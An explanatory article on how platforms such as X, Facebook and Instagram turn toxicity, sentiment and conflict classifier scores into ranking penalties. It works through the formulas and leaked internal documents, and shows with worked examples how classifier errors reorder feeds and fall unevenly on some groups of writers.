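# Toxicity, sentiment and conflict classifiers as penalties in recommender systems, and the effects of their errors

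## How does a classifier become a penalty in a recommender?

A recommender system selects items from a large collection to show a person and decides their order. On social media, it produces the feed, the list of posts a user scrolls through. Most large platforms order the feed chiefly by predicted engagement, meaning how likely the user is to like, answer, share or linger over each post. Many also run classifiers on the posts. A classifier is a model that takes a text and returns a number, such as an estimate of how likely readers are to find the text abusive. If a high number pushes a post down the feed, the classifier's output acts as a penalty, and the post's author loses readers even if the number is wrong.

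### One feed request, step by step

X, formerly Twitter, published much of its recommender's code in March 2023 and again in 2026, so its "For You" feed is unusually well documented. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt the 2023 version for a simulation. When a user asks for the feed, the system gathers about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user follows. A small, fast model thins the pool. A large neural network then takes several thousand facts about the user, the author and the post, and estimates a probability for each thing the user might do: reply, repost, like, open the author's profile, watch the video, react badly. The last stage multiplies each probability a by a weight w and adds up the products:

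E = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

With no penalty, this sum is the ranking score S, and the system sorts the posts by it.

In 2023 a predicted reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. In an invented example, one post asks which tomatoes survive a cold spring, and the network gives a certain user a 2% chance of replying, 5% of reposting and 10% of liking it. Multiplying each probability by its weight gives a score of 0.27 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.37. Another post reads "So glad the council has finally told the north side to stop ruining our town." The user is less likely to repost it (2%) or like it (4%) but has a 6% chance of replying, probably to object. That post scores 0.81 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.85, so it ranks higher.

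Facebook's feed works in much the same way. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a description the company updated in June 2026, a lightweight model picks about 500 posts from friends, groups and pages. The system then scores each post for relevance and sorts them. In a longer account, Meta says the system uses more than 100 prediction models. It predicts clicks and comments, as well as whether a post is problematic and should get less distribution, and combines all the predictions to set the final order.

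Li and Gao draw a useful line through this machinery. Estimating what a user will do is a forecasting task, and the forecast can be checked against what the user does. Setting the weights is a judgement by the platform about what each reaction is worth. Platforms revise that judgement often: by August 2026 X had cut the reply weight from 13.5 to 5.0. (The council post would still win, by 0.34 to 0.20.)

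X's sum already contains negative terms, because the network also predicts unwelcome reactions. Peter Mick, an X user who follows the published code, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in early December, compared with 0.708 for a like. These weights are less severe than they look because, as JOPR's blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, another outside reading of the code, points out, they multiply the predicted probability that this viewer will object, which is usually tiny, and not a count of complaints.

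*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a summary of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, classes toxicity scores among "quality metrics", which belong to the item and do not depend on who is looking. An error in a toxicity score therefore follows the post into every feed where it is a candidate, while an error in a forecast about one viewer affects only that viewer's feed.

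### Why platforms want the penalty

The council post beats the tomatoes because an angry reply adds as much to the sum as a friendly one. Evidence from real feeds suggests that the problem is general. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023 with the ten latest tweets from accounts those users followed. The users rated both sets without knowing which was which. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had picked. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed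 715 X users about their personal values and found that posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts in line with them. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) attributes this to people engaging more with what they disagree with.

Many participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had also found, inside their companies, that quality scores and predicted engagement were often negatively correlated, most strongly for political and health content. Some published results seem to contradict this. When Facebook moved a group of users to a mostly chronological feed in 2020, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70%. But the engagement-ranked feed it replaced already contained quality terms, so the experiment cannot show what engagement ranking would do without them.

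### Three kinds of classifier, one post

A toxicity classifier estimates how likely readers are to find a text rude, hateful or abusive. The council post contains no swearing or slurs, so a typical score might be 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A sentiment classifier estimates emotional tone, and "so glad" would give the post a positive score. Some sentiment classifiers instead estimate the emotion a text will provoke, which for a reader on the north side would likely be anger. The two differ enough that Milli and colleagues asked separately about the author's emotions and the reader's.

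A conflict classifier estimates whether a text expresses or will provoke hostility between people or groups. A post in which one half of a town gloats over the other might score 0.8. A toxicity penalty would barely lower the same post's rank, and a penalty on negative tone would, if anything, raise it relative to the posts around it. The choice of classifier therefore largely determines how the post ranks, before anyone sets the penalty's weight.

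### Three forms of penalty

Write p for the classifier's output, and suppose the platform uses the conflict classifier, which gives the council post p = 0.8 and the tomato post p = 0.05. The simplest penalty is subtraction:

S = E − λp

The penalty weight λ sets how many points a given classifier output subtracts from a post's score. At λ = 0.5, the council post falls from 0.85 to 0.45 and still ranks above the tomato post, now at about 0.35. At λ = 0.8, it falls to 0.21 and ranks below the tomato post, at 0.33. The order changes at λ = 0.64. Every post with the same p loses the same number of points, so a post with high predicted engagement can still rank well after the penalty, while one with low predicted engagement may not. A hostile post with the same p as the council post but a starting score of 0.30 would end below zero even at λ = 0.5.

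Li and Gao use the term "engagement fungibility" for this property of sums, in which any signal can make up for any other at a fixed rate. They simulated the spread of news links on X during the 2024 US election. Of 2,083 ways of resetting the weights, 74.3% widened the advantage of low-credibility links relative to the published weights, while a rule that multiplied the whole score narrowed it. None of the 2,083 added a new term such as λp, so the result doesn't show whether subtracting a penalty would work, but it does show why a designer might consider alternatives to a sum.

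Multiplication takes a share of the score where subtraction takes a fixed amount. The platform sets a threshold t, flags every post with p at or above it, and applies a discount d between 0 and 1:

S = E × d if p ≥ t, and S = E otherwise

With t = 0.7 and d = 0.5, the council post drops to 0.425 and still ranks above the tomato post, which now has no penalty and stays at 0.37. Their order reverses only if d is below about 0.44. A post at p = 0.69 keeps its full score and one at p = 0.70 loses half, a jump that subtraction does not produce. A smooth multiplier removes the jump. Li and Gao's rule has this shape, although it responds to predicted replies and quotes rather than to a harm classifier. The equivalent for a classifier would be S = E × σ((t − p)/s), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and s sets how gradual the slope is. At p = t the post keeps exactly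 half its score.

X routinely applies discounts of this kind. By JOPR's reading, the code multiplies the score of a post from an account the user does not follow by 0.75. Mick found another discount that X had built but left switched off. It cuts the score of such posts by 70% (d = 0.3) if they draw more than seven reposts per hundred likes, or far more link clicks than usual. X calls this discount "negativity", though it depends on a pattern of clicks and uses no model of the text. Multiplying a negative score by 0.5 raises it, so a platform that combines negative weights with discounts needs a floor. X's floor compresses negative totals into a narrow band just above zero before the discounts apply.

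Exclusion is the strictest penalty. If p ≥ t, the recommender removes the post from the candidate pool, however high its predicted engagement. Platforms usually reserve exclusion for posts that break a rule. Facebook drops posts flagged under its Community Standards while gathering candidates, and demotes some posts that break no rule, such as clickbait. *The Three-Part Recipe for Cleaning up Your News Feed* (Lyons, 2018) describes this division. Penalties can also vary between users. Meta's "Reduce" control lets users adjust how strongly Facebook demotes problematic posts in their own feeds.

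### In the score or in the training reward

All of these formulas act at serving time, when the system assembles a feed, and leave the prediction models unchanged. An engineer can change λ in a settings file, see the new order on the next request, and reverse the change. The platform can also calculate the penalty's exact effect on any single post's ranking.

The alternative is to put the penalty into the reward function on which a model trains:

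R = observed engagement − λp

The system shows posts, records what users do, computes R for each post shown, and adjusts the model so that choices with a high R become more likely. Over many rounds, the model learns whatever tends to accompany a high p, such as certain words, topics, authors or times of day. It will then show posts of that sort less often even if nobody runs the classifier on them. Random errors in p largely cancel out over millions of examples, but the model learns consistent errors as if they were correct. Undoing the penalty then requires retraining the model, and no settings file records how much the penalty affected a given post.

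A training reward can express aims that a post-by-post formula cannot. Cunningham and colleagues mention a change to YouTube's recommender, described in 2021, that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it. That aim concerns a person's viewing over time, which a single video's score does not measure.

### Four places where a platform can "maximise" something

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company pursues a goal, and the ranking formula is the lowest. A company can use a classifier at each level.

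| Level | Typical measures | How a toxicity classifier can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal ("topline") | Daily users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts | Its flags supply the estimate of toxic views that management tracks |
| Holdback goal, over 6–12 months | Difference from a group of users who did not get the new features | A team must lower toxic views relative to that group |
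| Launch criterion, over 1–2 weeks | Change in clicks, views and quality during a test | A feature that raises toxic views does not ship |
| Ranking function | Predicted clicks, predicted quality | λp, a discount or an exclusion in the score |

A platform with λ = 0 can still penalise toxicity, because a launch criterion filters out every feature that would have raised it. The levels can also conflict. Cunningham and colleagues cite a case in which YouTube lowered the scores of videos it judged trashy or tabloid-style. After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5%, so the change would have failed a launch criterion based on watch time alone. By the end of the third month, watch time had risen above that of the comparison group. Facebook ran the reverse experiment, removing several quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active and viewed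 about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. In both cases the terms mostly dealt with clickbait and similar content, so the results support a commercial case for quality penalties in general but provide little evidence about toxicity penalties in particular.

Results are suspect when the same classifier supplies both the ranking penalty and the measure of success. A harmful post that the classifier misses escapes the penalty and also goes uncounted, so the measured results improve whether the classifier catches harmful posts or misses them.

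### Counting the mistakes

Suppose 10,000 posts pass through a toxicity classifier, 200 of them are harmful, and the platform flags every post that scores 0.7 or higher.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 196 (false positives) | 346 |
| Not flagged | 50 (false negatives) | 9,604 | 9,654 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of all posts that are harmful, is 2%. Recall, the share of harmful posts that the classifier flags, is 150 out of 200, or 75%. Precision, the share of flagged posts that are harmful, is 150 out of 346, or 43%. Most penalized posts are therefore harmless, even though the false positive rate, the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags, is only 2%. Precision is low because the base rate is low. If 20% of posts were harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of 90% with the same recall and false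 positive rate.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At 0.9 the classifier might flag only 120 posts, 90 of them harmful, which raises precision to 75% and lowers recall to 45%. X appears to balance these errors differently depending on whether the reader follows the account. JOPR found that the code applies 26 more checks to posts from strangers than to posts from accounts the user follows, including "high recall" spam classifiers, which catch more spam but also flag more innocent posts. A reader loses less when X wrongly hides a stranger's post than when it wrongly hides a friend's.

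In the table, "harmful" means that somebody labeled the item harmful. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on outside raters' judgments of harassment can miss what users experience as harassment, partly because the raters do not know how the two people involved are related.

Calibration matters most when the classifier's output is subtracted from a post's score. A classifier is calibrated if, of the posts it scores at 0.7, about 70% are harmful. Flagging posts requires only a sensible cut-off, but S = E − λp depends on the size of p, so a classifier that returns 0.8 for posts of which 40% are harmful subtracts twice the intended penalty. This can easily happen when half of the training examples were harmful but only 2% of the feed is. Halving λ fixes the problem if the classifier doubles every probability, but no single λ can be right for everyone if it overstates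 harm for one group of writers and not for another.

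## Which platforms have used such penalties, and how?

X has published the weights in its ranking formula, while Instagram, YouTube and Meta have described what they demote without giving numbers. Most of what outsiders know about the size of Facebook's penalties and how they failed comes from the Facebook Papers, internal documents that former product manager Frances Haugen gave to US authorities in 2021.

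### Anger, bullying and "troll-like" comments on Facebook

In late 2017 Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less. The company responded with a new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), which gave each kind of interaction a point value, according to Metz in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Facebook's ranking formula counted an emoji reaction such as "love", "sad" or "angry" as five likes, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of a Washington Post report on the leaked documents. One employee asked whether this would fill the feed with controversial posts. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Disapproving comments also raised a post's rank, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content*, another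 report on the documents.

Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, released 37 of the documents, and three of the notes concern hostile reactions and comments. One is about p(anger), the predicted probability that a post will draw an angry reaction. Facebook tested p(anger) as a way to make angry reactions count for less in ranking and in demotions. It is a sentiment classifier for the reader's emotion, and unlike a count of reactions, it is available before anybody has seen the post. Its weakness is that it can be high for both a cruel post and a news report about cruelty, because readers get angry at both.

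Another note sets out a plan to stop counting bullying comments, spammy comments and posts that beg for engagement towards the MSI metric in Deltoid, the tool Facebook's teams used to read the results of experiments. This would change a criterion for launching features, not the ranking score. Without the change, bullying comments provoked by a new feature would count in its favour. If a comment is wrongly classified as bullying under this plan, its writer loses no readers, but a feature that encourages rough joking between friends, for example, would look less popular than it is.

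The remaining note reports an experiment in which Facebook demoted "troll-like" comments under people's posts. Meta's public rules included a similar penalty in December 2024, shortly before the company announced a retreat from demotions. They said that Meta demotes comments it predicts people will hide or report. The prediction rests partly on whether people have often reported similar comments, so Meta can demote a harmless comment because it resembles comments that people have reported.

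Facebook had its clearest success when it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, after several smaller adjustments. This required no classifier for hostile text. The company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. The "love" and "sad" reactions kept their higher weights.

All of this comes from Workplace, Facebook's internal message board. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former member of Facebook's integrity staff, which worked on harmful content, warns against reading too much into it. The former employee says that anyone at the company could post about anything, often with little knowledge of the subject, and that many of the supposed internal debates were off-the-cuff remarks by people with no part in the decision. The released copies hide names and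 job titles, so readers can't easily tell an engineer's measurements from a bystander's opinion. Write-ups of experiments deserve more trust than comments, and readers can check arithmetic whoever did it.

### Why halving a score did nothing

Facebook's systems could halve the score of a post they identified as bad (S = E × d, with d = 0.5). This pushed most flagged posts well down the feed. But scores had no upper limit, and Nieman Lab reports that a few reached a billion.

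Suppose a penalty halves the score of flagged posts, and the best competing post in someone's feed scores 2,000. A flagged post that starts at 3,000 drops to 1,500 and loses its place, but one that starts at a billion drops to 500 million and stays at the top. It would take 19 halvings to bring it below 2,000. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working" ("civic" was Facebook's word for political content). On its own, this is the kind of remark the former integrity worker had in mind, but the arithmetic supports it.

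An internal report of October 2019 described the same problem with a much harsher penalty. According to Bloomberg, even a 90% demotion made little difference to posts that other parts of the system had amplified hundreds of times. If b is the boost, the score is

S = E × b × d

With b = 300 and d = 0.1, the post ends up with 30 times its original score, whether the boost or the demotion comes first. Cancelling the boost would require d = 1/300, a demotion of 99.7%. The report's author partly blamed the way the company worked, since different teams wrote code with conflicting effects, and worried that the feed was turning into "an arms race".

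Because of these failures, a classifier's mistakes harm ordinary users' posts more than viral ones. An ordinary post's score is close to those of the posts it competes with, so a wrong flag can lose it most of its readers. A viral post's score can be high enough to keep its audience after the same penalty, so the penalty has the least effect on the most widely seen posts, even when they are correctly flagged.

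X's current formula is less prone to this problem because it multiplies fixed weights by probabilities, and a probability can't exceed 1. Apart from a few terms measured in seconds, such as viewing time, the sum can never be higher than the total of the positive weights. A platform whose scores have no such limit can impose one before it applies the discount:

S = min(E, C) × d

Here C is the highest score that any post can carry into the penalty. The other option is to remove the boost itself. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook did this in 2021, when it stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise political posts. Two other platforms represented at their workshop also used modified ranking for political and health content. This approach still depends on a classifier, but identifying a post's topic is less contentious than judging whether the post is abusive.

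A demotion can also stop working because of a software fault. In March 2022 Alex Heath reported in The Verge, citing an internal Facebook document, that the feed had been increasing views of posts from repeat sources of misinformation by as much as 30% worldwide, when it should have been reducing them. Engineers noticed the surge in October 2021 but couldn't find the cause, and it faded and returned until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. During that time the feed also failed to properly demote probable nudity and violence. Meta replied that the fault had caused small, temporary increases in its internal metrics and had no meaningful long-term effect. A fault like this is hard to spot from outside, because users see only a slightly different feed and people whose posts gain views have no reason to complain.

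### How Facebook chose the strength of a penalty

When a penalty did work, Facebook still weighed it against use of the app. In 2020 it tested a demotion for posts that a model predicted users would call "bad for the world". According to a summary on the company's internal network, the results were good except that people opened Facebook less often. The team then tested a version that covered more posts but demoted each of them less, which corresponds to a lower λ in the ranking formula. This version left more objectionable posts in the feed than the first one did, but it had no effect on how often people opened the app or how long they stayed, and Facebook approved it.

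Bloomberg reported from the documents that staff who proposed new measures against harmful content had to explain any possible effect on growth. According to a document from December 2020, the Public Policy team, whose members deal with elected officials, commonly vetoed launches that would have hurt "politically sensitive actors". A Facebook spokesman responded that the people who set the company's content standards also consult its operations, engineering, safety and civil rights staff. He added that Facebook has to balance safety against the ability of billions of people to express themselves.

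### Instagram: demoting posts that may break a rule

Instagram, which Meta owns, has been more open about the kinds of post it penalises. Its *How We Address Potentially Harmful Content on Feed and Stories* (2022) announced that posts that may contain bullying or hate speech, or encourage violence, would appear lower in the feeds of the author's followers. Until then, Instagram had mainly demoted misinformation in those feeds. It later began demoting posts that may contain nudity or offer regulated goods such as tobacco.

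Instagram removes posts that it has found to break its rules and demotes doubtful cases, so false positives are probably more common among these demoted posts than among removed ones. One signal is whether a caption resembles an earlier one that broke the rules. Someone who quotes an insult to object to it may well write such a caption. The penalty applies only to that post, not to the rest of the account. Instagram also demotes a post for a particular user if that user's reporting history suggests that they would report it.

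Instagram Engineering's older post *Five things I learned about working on content quality at Instagram* explains how classifiers fit into recommendations on Explore and hashtag pages, where users see posts from accounts they don't follow. A "write-path" classifier runs once, when a photo or video is uploaded, and uses only the image and caption. A "read-path" model runs every time a user opens Explore. It rescores each candidate using the upload-time results, the comments and other engagement so far, and signals about the author. The team found the read-path model more precise and reliable for ranking. Because this model uses new engagement, a post's harm score can change after publication. If hostile comments raise the score, the person being attacked can lose readers.

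Instagram kept both models. The upload-time classifiers filter the pool before ranking, and the engineers set them to flag few posts, nearly all of them correctly. These classifiers are also useful for rare kinds of violation, which have too few training examples for the read-path model to learn from. The read-path model handles the harder cases during ranking.

Instagram's engineers warn about fixed thresholds, such as flagging every post that scores 0.7 or above, because the same score didn't mean the same thing every day. The models depended on many other systems, and a fault in one of them could shift all the scores overnight. The team therefore switched to percentiles, so that the filter acted on a fixed share of posts with the highest scores. This keeps a shift in scores from changing how many posts are flagged, but it causes errors when the share of harmful posts changes. If the filter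 always flags the top 2% and only 1% of posts are harmful that day, at least half of the flagged posts are harmless. If a riot pushes the harmful share to 4%, the filter misses at least half of the harmful posts. Daily calibration against fresh human labels avoids both problems, and the engineers planned to add it.

They had already combined human labels and classifier scores to measure the results of experiments. Labelling a sample of posts from each experiment by hand was slow and gave results too uncertain to use. So the team used a small set of labels to estimate how likely a violation was at each classifier score, then applied those probabilities to every post. The labels give some protection against the circularity of using one classifier both to set a penalty and to measure its success.

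### YouTube: a penalty for tabloid style

Watch time recovered after YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, according to Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive quoted in a management book by the investor John Doerr. This is the most favourable commercial result that any platform has reported for a demotion. Goodrow is well placed to know, but he is describing his own company's success, and no published study supports his figures.

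In 2021 YouTube confirmed that it uses two predicted labels in ranking, "sensationalistic tabloid content" and "authoritative content". It did not publish the labels' weights or the classifiers' error rates. The tabloid label concerns style, so it would probably apply to a video with a lurid title about a celebrity's divorce but might not apply to a calm speech against an ethnic minority.

### X: predicted reports and labels for insults

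X penalizes posts in two ways. It lowers a post's score based on how it predicts the viewer will react, and it uses labels on the post to determine whether strangers can see it at all.

X gives the forecasts heavy weights. Social Media Today reports that in the code X released in August 2026, a predicted report had a weight of −234, a predicted mute −59 and a predicted block −31. At those weights, the council post scored 0.34 for the user in the earlier example, and a predicted 0.15% chance that this user will report it would cancel that score. For a reader on the north side who often reports such posts, the forecast has much the same effect as a conflict classifier, although nobody has labelled the text as hostile. Twitter's formula already gave negative feedback a high weight when it was first published in 2023, and the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed this because it let users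 improve their own feeds.

According to Mick, once X has labelled a post as an insult aimed at a person, the post never reaches the "For You" feed of anyone who doesn't follow the author, so d = 0 for non-followers and d = 1 for followers. X says in *Our approach to recommendations* that it also doesn't recommend posts it considers "marginally abusive", or posts that its automated systems have flagged but no human has reviewed. X acknowledges that some of these flags may be errors, so an author can lose every reader outside their own followers before anyone has checked the flag.

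JOPR found that these checks run in a separate system after the ranking. That system can let a post through, cover it with a warning that the viewer can tap away, or drop it. The ranking stage selects 50 posts for 35 places so that dropped posts don't leave gaps. Dropping a post can also remove the conversation that depends on it, so one false positive can hide several people's writing.

X has recently built a penalty that falls between these layers. Its language model, Grok, now labels posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. If a post has the label for replies, the ranking leaves out its predicted replies. For the council post, that would remove 0.30 of its 0.34 points. But the tomato post is also a request for replies, and a mistaken label would cut its score from 0.20 to 0.10. Mick found in early December 2026 that X was looking up these labels for the top 200 candidates in each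 feed. The final switch is missing from the public code, so he could only infer that the penalty was active.

X has also changed how much it rewards replies. 404 Media reports that Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, told users the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait (posts written to provoke anger). Bier called the remedy a "15x boost" for friends' posts. But by JOPR's reading of the code, X adds 15 points to the usual reply weight of 5 when the author and the viewer follow each other, so predicted replies count four times as much for a friend's post as for a stranger's. The change reduces the relative weight of arguments with strangers, and it can't misclassify slang as abuse because it doesn't involve analyzing the text.

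It is unclear how much these measures reduce abuse on X. The closest figure predates Elon Musk's purchase of the platform. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Twitter users with a chronological feed viewed "marginally abusive" content at a rate about 8% higher than users with the ranked feed. As in Facebook's chronological test, the ranked feed included quality terms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

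### What X's published code leaves out

The August release was 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one and included filters and settings as well as the ranking code. Anyone can now calculate how much a label or a predicted report would lower a post's score. It's harder to find out why a post received its label or prediction. X (2026) describes the ranking model as a version of the neural network behind Grok, and such a network's behaviour depends on trained parameters that nobody can read like a list of rules. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from a German media research institute, argues that biases visible in the source code of earlier releases are now inside the model, because it learned from users who respond most to emotional and insulting posts. The model can therefore favour insulting authors by predicting more replies to their posts, even if the weight on replies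 is the same for every author.

Outsiders must also trust that the published code is the code X runs, as several commenters pointed out under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X did add a page called "Under the Hood", where users who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file of the labels on their account and posts. That should help people who suspect a false positive. But Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled*, a blogger's reading of the code, points out that X exempts some accounts from a label on their replies but can still set the ranking score of those replies to zero. Since the new page shows only labels, these users would not see the demotion there.

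### Bluesky and TikTok

Bluesky, a smaller network where users can choose among feeds built by other people, applies its penalties mainly to replies. In October 2025 it announced that it was using a new model to detect replies that are toxic, spammy, off-topic or in bad faith, and that it would rank them lower in threads, search results and notifications. Because one model covers all these faults, a reply that is only off-topic can receive the penalty meant for abuse, and its author cannot tell which fault the model found.

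TikTok relies on excluding certain kinds of video from its "For You" feed, where most viewing happens, while allowing them to stay on the platform. Its community guidelines list these kinds but don't give the thresholds at which its classifiers apply the rules.

### Error rates

Companies disclose less about their classifiers' error rates than about their weights, though some have the figures. Instagram's engineers recommend calculating precision and recall every day and built dashboards to do so, but their article gives no values. X admits that automated flags may be wrong but does not publish how often they are.

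The Facebook Papers show that Facebook staff also examined problems with demotions. Cameron and colleagues list a 2021 warning that certain demotions were less accurate than they should have been, partly because the system relied on web addresses. In another document, an employee proposes ways to measure the "collateral damage" that demotions do to viewers' feeds. A third describes concern that restrictions and demotions were falling disproportionately on posts about Palestine. Facebook also considered how open to be about its demotions in the countries it classed as at risk, and by Cameron and colleagues' summary, its answer was not very open.

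## How does a classifier's error change what is recommended?

A feed shows posts in order of score, so a classifier's mistake affects readers only if it changes that order. Let h be the harm score that a post ought to receive and e the classifier's error, so that p = h + e. Under the subtractive penalty S = E − λp, the ranking score becomes

S = (E − λh) − λe

The bracketed term is the score the platform intended to give the post. The classifier's error shifts that score by λe. An overestimate of harm lowers it and an underestimate raises it.

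### When two posts swap places

Suppose post 1 ought to rank above post 2, with a gap of g between their scores. If the classifier overstates the harm in post 1 by e and gets post 2 right, the posts swap places when

λe > g

Suppose a recommender subtracts λ times a classifier's score from each post's ranking score, and post 1 would lead post 2 by g if the classifier were correct. If the classifier's errors on the two posts are e₁ and e₂, the posts swap places when λ(e₁ − e₂) > g, so only the difference between the errors affects their order. A classifier that adds 0.2 to every post's score therefore doesn't change the order of the feed, while one that adds 0.05 only to posts written in a certain way can reorder it.

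The same error moves a post down more places when scores are closer together. On a hypothetical platform with 10,000 posts whose intended scores are spaced evenly from 0 to 1, neighbouring posts are 0.0001 apart. At λ = 0.5, an error of 0.1 lowers a post's score by 0.05, enough to drop it below 500 others. If only the first 1,100 places get many readers, the cut-off is 0.89, and an error of that size would push out any post scoring between 0.89 and 0.94, a range that includes almost half of the top posts.

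Real scores are less evenly spaced. *Local Stability of Rankings* (Campbell and Moskovitch, 2026) uses the term "dense region" for a stretch of closely matched items and illustrates it with a ranking of fictitious universities. The top university would fall to third place with four fewer publications, but it would take 17 fewer to move it to fourth, because the next group's scores are much lower. Likewise, a wrong penalty in a feed can move a post down many places within a dense region but leave a post with a clear lead where it is. *A Nutritional Label for Rankings* (2018) proposes a label that warns readers that a ranking is unstable if its scores decrease too slowly from one place to the next.

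### What a larger λ buys

Raising λ increases the penalty on hostile posts and the cost of every error in the same proportion. The difference between two posts' scores is

S₁ − S₂ = (E₁ − E₂) − λ(h₁ − h₂) − λ(e₁ − e₂)

On the invented platform, 500 of the 10,000 posts are hostile, so about 90% of all possible pairs consist of two harmless posts. If the correct harm score is the same for all harmless posts, h₁ − h₂ is zero for these pairs, and a larger λ only adds error. If the errors are random, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and post 1 should lead by 0.05, the feed puts the two posts in the wrong order 24% of the time at λ = 0.5 and 36% of the time at λ = 1. This rate approaches 50% as λ grows further.

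A larger λ does help when one post in a pair is hostile, up to a point. If predicted engagement gives the hostile post a lead of 0.2, and its harm score ought to be 0.8 higher, then λ = 0.25 only cancels the lead and leaves the order to chance. At λ = 0.5 the harmless post ranks higher more than 99% of the time, so raising λ further gains almost nothing. It also does little about a hostile post that the classifier has missed. If such a post has p = 0.05, doubling λ from 0.5 to 1 lowers its score by only 0.025.

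A platform can at least check how much its choice of λ matters. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) suggests trying nearby weights and measuring how much the ranking changes. If tiny changes in the weights produce very different rankings, the chosen weights may look cherry-picked.

### What 970 flags do to the feed

Suppose the invented platform flags posts instead of subtracting λp, and demotes every flagged post far enough to keep it out of the top of the feed. Its classifier has a recall of 80%. The false positive rate is 5% for most writers but 15% for one group, perhaps speakers of a dialect, who write 10% of the harmless posts. Without a penalty, 10% of harmless posts and 30% of hostile posts would reach the top.

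| | Posts | Flagged | At the top without a penalty | At the top with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 500 | 400 | 150 | 30 |
| Harmless, from the group | 950 | 143 | 95 | 81 |
| Harmless, from everyone else | 8,550 | 427 | 855 | 812 |
| Total | 10,000 | 970 | 1,100 | 923 |

The classifier is wrong about 570 of the 970 posts it flags, and 25% of the wrongful flags fall on the group's posts. The penalty still cuts the hostile share at the top from 13.6% to 3.3%, but it also removes 57 harmless posts from the top. Filling the 177 empty places with the next posts in line would change the share slightly. The group loses 15% of its harmless posts at the top, while everyone else loses 5%.

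Of all flagged posts, 41% are hostile, but the share is 68% among those that would otherwise have reached the top, because hostile posts are more common there. The other 513 wrongly flagged posts would not have reached the top anyway, though their authors may still lose the few readers they had.

The threefold advantage of hostile posts is a made-up figure, but some evidence suggests that the direction is right. The Integrity Institute's *Ranked Feeds and the Harms They Pose*, a presentation from an association of people who have worked on platform safety, says harmful content is more common at higher predicted-engagement scores. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 Facebook analysis, which found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to rate as low quality on the company's own scale.

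### Why the remaining misses gather at the top

After the platform demotes the flagged posts, 9,030 posts remain. Hostile posts are 100 of these, or 1.1%, but they make up 3.3% of the posts at the top of the feed. Because the classifier missed them, they aren't penalized and still get the engagement that hostility attracts, so the system ranks them above harmless posts.

The concentration is greater if the classifier tends to miss the most engaging hostile posts. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of fans of romance video games, used a toxicity detector with a recall of 0.80 on the Chinese network Weibo and 0.78 on Reddit, and found that its misses "are not random". Suppose the invented classifier catches only 60% of the hostile posts that would otherwise reach the top, perhaps because sarcasm is popular and hard to detect, but catches enough of the others to keep its overall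 recall at 80%. Then 60 hostile posts stay at the top and their share is 6.3%, which can't be seen from the overall recall.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, usually put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between M and G. In a penalised feed, M is the ranking score S, G is the intended score E − λh, and ξ is −λe. Choosing posts with a high S therefore favours both posts with a high intended score and posts whose harm the classifier has understated.

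*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the mildest form, "regressional Goodhart", which occurs whenever the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), if the noise is independent of the goal, selection pressure divides between the two in proportion to their variances. If error accounted for a fifth of the variance in S, a post scoring one point above average would have a true value averaging only 0.8 points above the mean. Posts with a higher S would still be better on average, but by less than the difference in S.

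Stricter selection can do harm if large errors are common enough. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the error ξ is normally distributed, the correlation between M and G among the top items fades only very slowly as selection gets stricter. When ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation turns negative, and further selection does harm. They estimate that with thick-tailed errors and an overall correlation of ρ, selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, this limit is about 14%. A feed that keeps 50 posts out of 1,500, roughly the proportions on X, would need a correlation of about 0.9994.

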